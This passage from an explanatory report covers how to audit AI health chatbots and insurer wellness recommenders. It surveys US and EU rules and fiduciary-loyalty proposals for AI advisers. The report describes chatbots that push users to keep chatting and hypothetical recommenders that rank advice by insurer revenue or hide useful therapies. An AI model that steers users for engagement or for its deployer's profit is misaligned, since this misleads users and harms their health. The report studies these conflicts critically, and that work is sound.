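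| Judging the answers | An accurate answer can still mislead through its tone or what it omits, and a language model acting as judge may share the fault |
| Repeating the test | Companies change the models and their instructions without notice or a traceable version number |

The paper gives no counts of prompts or differences found, so it is evidence about the barriers to auditing, not about how any chatbot behaves. All five barriers would also affect an audit of a wellness coach that runs on a language model. The second barrier is especially serious for matched profiles, because two accounts may differ in ways the auditor cannot see.

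Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured one of these problems. Most researchers test chatbots through an API, the connection that programmers use, because it is much faster than typing into the website. Pu and colleagues sent 50 real patients' questions to the same version of OpenAI's model through both, three times each, and sent them to ChatGPT Health as well. (Its health mode activated for only 42 of the questions.)

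| Share of replies that invited the user to continue | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 67% | Not tested |

Testing through the API would have understated how often GPT-5.3 encouraged ordinary users to keep chatting and overstated it for GPT-5.4. An audit of engagement therefore has to use the real product. The medical content differed much less, so an API may be good enough for a first check of which medical tests a model recommends. But Pu and colleagues used accounts without memory of earlier chats or connected medical records, and either feature could change how the real product behaves. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that researchers may treat API results as good enough simply because chat websites are harder to study.

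Gorijavolu and colleagues propose four remedies. Developers would disclose which kinds of information about a user can affect health answers, without revealing their algorithms. They would publish version numbers and meaningful lists of changes. They would give researchers a safe harbour, which would let them test the consumer product at scale, under agreed rules, without the threat of a ban or a lawsuit. Health chatbots would face continuing checks after release, as some medical devices do.

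These remedies would make matched profiles much more reliable. An audit of whose objective a recommender pursues would also need the company to disclose who pays for the advice, which actions it left off its list and how much weight the payer gets. Pu and colleagues doubt that researchers can solve the access problem on their own and want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to let researchers test the product that patients use.

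## Who can require an audit, and whether advisers owe users loyalty

Regulators can demand records from insurers and vendors that no outside researcher could obtain. But they can use this power only to enforce specific rules, and the rules on wellness programmes mostly concern prices, privacy, discrimination and medical claims. To act on an audit of whose objective an app pursues, a regulator would also need authority over what the app recommends. The table shows what the main US and EU rules covered in early December 2026.

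| Rule | Main subject | Does it reach the choice of recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on wellness incentives | Size and fairness of rewards | Barely: the programme needs a reasonable chance of improving health |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employers' medical questions and examinations | No |
| FDA general-wellness guidance | Medical claims and physical risk | No, if the advice stays clear of diagnosis and treatment |
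| US consumer protection law | Deceptive and unfair practices | Yes, if the company misleads users or does substantial harm |
| Colorado's insurance algorithm law | Unfair discrimination | Only if the advice discriminates |
| Colorado's automated decisions law (from 2027) | Access to services such as insurance and health care | No: it excludes product recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Insurance pricing, manipulation | Only if the advice is manipulative and likely to do significant harm |
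| EU data protection law | Personal data | No, but users can obtain their own records |
| EU insurance sales law | Advice on insurance policies | Only if the app recommends insurance |

### US employers and life insurers

US health law limits how much an employer's health plan can pay people for walking a set distance or reaching a target weight. The reward can be worth up to 30% of the cost of cover ($2,700 on a plan that costs $9,000 a year), or 50% in programmes to reduce smoking. The limit does not apply to rewards that require only taking part, such as completing a questionnaire.

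The programme must also be "reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease". This test concerns the programme's content but is easy to pass. A prompt to walk can pass because it has a reasonable chance of improving health, even if the app shows it in place of an expensive therapy that would help the member far more.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), employers can ask staff about their health for a wellness programme only if taking part is voluntary. No current rule specifies how large a reward can be before it puts too much pressure on them to join. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA at work, set a limit of 30% in 2016, but a federal court struck it down with effect from 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only token gifts, such as a water bottle, in many programmes, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks.

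In December 2024, the commission published a fact sheet on wearables, such as smart watches and rings, that monitor employees' physical or mental condition (EEOC, 2024). Groom Law Group's *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC's New Wearable Devices Guidance* explains that, in the commission's view, an employer collecting such data might be conducting a medical examination under the ADA. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the commission has also withdrawn this fact sheet and eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, the kind of staff an audit would need. The ADA has not changed, so an employer that makes staff wear a health tracker may still be breaking it.

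Life insurers have more freedom than employers in how they run wellness programmes. Prince wrote in *Are Wellness-Based Insurance Products Really a Win For Everyone?* (2019) that the ADA and the other main federal laws on employers' wellness programmes clearly or arguably do not apply to life insurers' programmes. State laws against unfair discrimination and rebates might apply, but nobody had then tested whether they did.

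### US device and consumer regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat disease. In guidance revised in January 2026, the agency said it does not intend to apply its device requirements to low-risk general wellness products. These now include some wearables that estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin, if their makers do not offer them for medical use. Six months earlier, the agency had warned WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. The guidance deals with claims and physical risk, so a digital coach that recommends its maker's sleep course to every tired user could easily comply.

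The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has powers better suited to an audit. It can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it asked seven companies with AI companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, how they make money from engagement, among other things. A similar order to makers of AI health coaches could cover system prompts, reward signals and referral contracts.

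To act on the answers, the FTC would have to show that a company had misled users or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. It might well have a case against an app that promises to put users' health first but ranks actions by revenue, though the case would be harder if the app made no such promise. The FTC also has limited power over insurers, because Congress left insurance regulation mainly to the states.

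### State insurance regulators

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin only guides insurers in following existing law; it is not a model law or regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026) reports that about half the states had adopted at least part of the bulletin by April 2026.

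Twelve states have also been testing a questionnaire for insurers. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists its four parts: how much AI the insurer uses, how it manages the risks, details of high-risk systems, and the data they use. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* reports that states can make participation mandatory and plan to rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. The NAIC (2026) planned to consider adopting the questionnaire in November. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is also widening the pilot. An insurer would probably have to mention its recommender, but might not have to describe it in detail unless it was classed as high-risk.

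Colorado has gone furthest. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) lets the state's insurance commissioner examine an insurer's use of an algorithm in any "insurance practice", which includes marketing and utilization management (controlling members' use of care). A health recommender could plausibly fall under either.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the detailed rules from life insurers to car and health insurers. The rules cover models that use outside data about consumers, including biometric data and readings from connected devices. Insurers must keep an inventory of these models that lists each one's purpose and outputs, and must give the regulator any documents it needs about vendors' models. Since July 2026, the regulator has been able to request this material from health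 insurers.

An auditor could learn a lot from the inventory, but an insurer could describe a model's purpose as "better health" without naming its label or reward signal. The rules also don't cover health insurers' models that use only medical records. The larger problem is that the 2021 law forbids only unfair discrimination, and an app that withheld a valuable therapy from all members equally to save money would not discriminate against anyone.

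Colorado has not yet settled how insurers should test for discrimination. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the state again excused insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts standards. Documents the commissioner obtains are confidential by law, though the commissioner can publish aggregated or anonymised data.

A broader Colorado law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies will have to tell people when software materially influences a decision about their access to services such as health care or insurance, but the definition of such decisions excludes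 "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search". Insurers subject to the 2021 law count as already compliant in their insurance business, and organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the office gets $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

Other states are focusing on similar decisions. In December 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a plan that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions.

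### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. Insurers and their suppliers will have to document these systems, and authorities will be able to demand the documents. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the act, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions. The agreement moves the date to December 2027. In a scheme like Vitality, the high-risk category could include software that turns a member's status into a premium, but probably not software that only chooses the member's next action.

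The act also bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause significant harm. This has applied since February 2025 and can cover recommendations, but a needless blood test would rarely do enough harm to trigger the ban.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, users can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and for the logic behind any fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain how it used the person's data in such a decision, and cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets. A prompt to take a walk probably has no such effect. Still, a few thousand users could request their records and give them to an auditor, who could compare what the app recommended to different users.

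The Insurance Distribution Directive imposes a duty much closer to loyalty. Insurance sellers must act "honestly, fairly and professionally in accordance with the best interests of their customers", and their pay must not conflict with that duty. The directive would apply if an insurer's app recommended a more expensive policy, but probably not if the app recommended a walk instead of a scan.

Neither Colorado's commissioner nor a European regulator could object to an app simply because it put the insurer's interest ahead of the member's. Suppose an insurer's app ranks an expensive but beneficial therapy last for every member, makes no misleading promises and keeps its data secure. Colorado's commissioner could examine the model but would find no discrimination. A European regulator would find no unfair price or privacy violation. The German ruling against Generali's Vitality policy would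 not help, because it concerned unclear contract terms.

### The proposal for a duty of loyalty

Some scholars would fill this gap with fiduciary law, which governs trustees, lawyers and doctors. A fiduciary has discretion over another person's important interests when that person cannot easily protect themselves. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries", because people entrust them with sensitive data much as they do their doctors. Two papers from 2026 apply fiduciary duties to AI advisers.

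*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty of loyalty on how an assistant presents itself, while Balkin emphasised the data a company holds. If a company designs an assistant to seem attentive and competent, people will trust it as they would a human adviser, so the company should accept an adviser's responsibilities. No such duty applies to conversational AI today. Under Erickson's proposal, an assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to advise. The company could still pursue engagement but would have to put users' interests first.

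In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the duty would begin only if the developer had undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. The strength of that undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much the user discloses and how long they use it. An AI coach that discusses someone's weight and sleep for months would easily qualify, but a ranked list of prompts is less clear. Each company would be responsible for what it controls, so an insurer that writes a coach's system prompt would be responsible for the prompt, and the company that trained the underlying model would be responsible for the training.

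Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might optimise. Optimising signals that track benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. Optimising engagement tied to revenue or retention creates a conflict of interest. On this view, the LowSalt4Life researchers, who rewarded app use but did not profit from it, had at worst chosen a poor proxy. A vendor paid per active user would be disloyal for using the same reward, even with identical code.

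### Why a conflict is a breach even without harm

Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest affected the decision. The beneficiary cannot tell whether she chose the business because it was the best investment or because it paid her, and fiduciary law protects people from having to rely on judgement that may be self-interested.

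Under a duty of loyalty, an auditor would have to prove that revenue or savings shaped a ranking, not that the ranking harmed members. Proving harm could take a large trial and many years of medical records, while proving influence takes the reward signal, the contracts and the internal emails. If Practice Fusion had owed patients this duty, letting Purdue's marketers influence the menu would have breached it, whether or not any prescription changed.

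The duty would not forbid profit. Lange lets developers consider commercial factors if they do not put their own interests above the user's. An insurer could recommend a walk that also saves it money, if it would have recommended the walk anyway. Cases are difficult when nobody at the company knows what it would have recommended without the saving.

### Objections

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal, Lina Khan and David Pozen, pointed out in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users if its profits depended on acting against their interests. Erickson answers a similar worry by pointing out that law firms and medical practices also have to make money, yet work under fiduciary duties. A legal duty to users would limit what directors could do for shareholders, just as other laws do. But a company that makes its money from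 engagement would still have a strong reason to do only the minimum the duty required. Critics also fear that a weak duty would replace stronger regulation, but Lange presents the duty as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

Users often do not pay for the advice, but fiduciary duties do not depend on payment. Guardians, for example, owe them to children. US law already requires the people who manage an employer's health plan to act solely in its members' interests, even though the employer pays much of the cost. However, the Supreme Court has limited how far this duty applies to medical decisions. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a doctor made a patient with an inflamed abdomen wait eight days for a scan at a facility run by the doctor's own organisation, and her appendix burst during the wait. The organisation's doctors owned it and profited from keeping costs down, but the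 court ruled that such treatment decisions were not fiduciary acts under employee benefits law. The patient had already won damages for malpractice, a remedy that few users of a wellness app would have.

An insurer could also argue that it has to be fair to all its members. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. One solution would be to apply the duty of loyalty to advice but not to budgets. The insurer could openly refuse to pay for a treatment, but its app would not be allowed to hide the treatment from a member who would benefit.

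Proving disloyalty would be hard, because users rarely see how a company chose their advice. Courts often address this problem by requiring a fiduciary with a personal interest in a transaction to show that it was fair. A similar rule for AI advisers would encourage companies to keep the audit trails Lange recommends, which record the basis for decisions that affect users. Somebody would still have to discover the conflict first, so the rule would work much better if a regulator could inspect those records without waiting for a complaint.

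### Disclosure, separation and bans

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Erickson suggests that an assistant could state a conflict at the top of its message whenever a reasonable person would consider it compromised. Lange is sceptical of warnings, at least about flattery, because users forget them or assume that the present conversation is an exception. In the e-book experiment, labels did little to protect people. Labels also cannot tell users about a therapy that the app never mentions. Disclosure to an auditor is likely to achieve more than disclosure to users, because an auditor can compare thousands of recommendations.

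Separation keeps the commercial interest but stops it from shaping the advice. Lange proposes taking control of training and evaluation away from staff responsible for engagement, and having independent reviewers check the results. Lange doubts that current methods can fully separate engagement from what commercial assistants learn to do. Health apps have an advantage because PEARL and REINFORCE have already trained algorithms on step counts and pill-taking instead of app use. At an insurer, clinicians could rank the actions by health benefit while the finance department decided only which to subsidise. The subsidies would still influence members, but members could see them.

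Lange argues that a company must stop an activity if it can neither remove nor neutralise the conflict of interest. The law sometimes requires this directly. With some exceptions, US law bars a doctor from referring Medicare patients to a laboratory in which the doctor has a financial interest. A similar ban would stop a coach from recommending its maker's blood tests, and an auditor could check compliance by examining the coach's replies. The law could still let the coach recommend a type of test without naming a seller, so that users don't miss tests they need.

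A ban would work less well for insurers, which cannot give up their interest in lower claims. The law could forbid them to run recommenders, but that would also end prompts that get more people screened for cancer. Separation looks like the better remedy for insurers, provided a regulator can inspect the ranking and the reasons for it.
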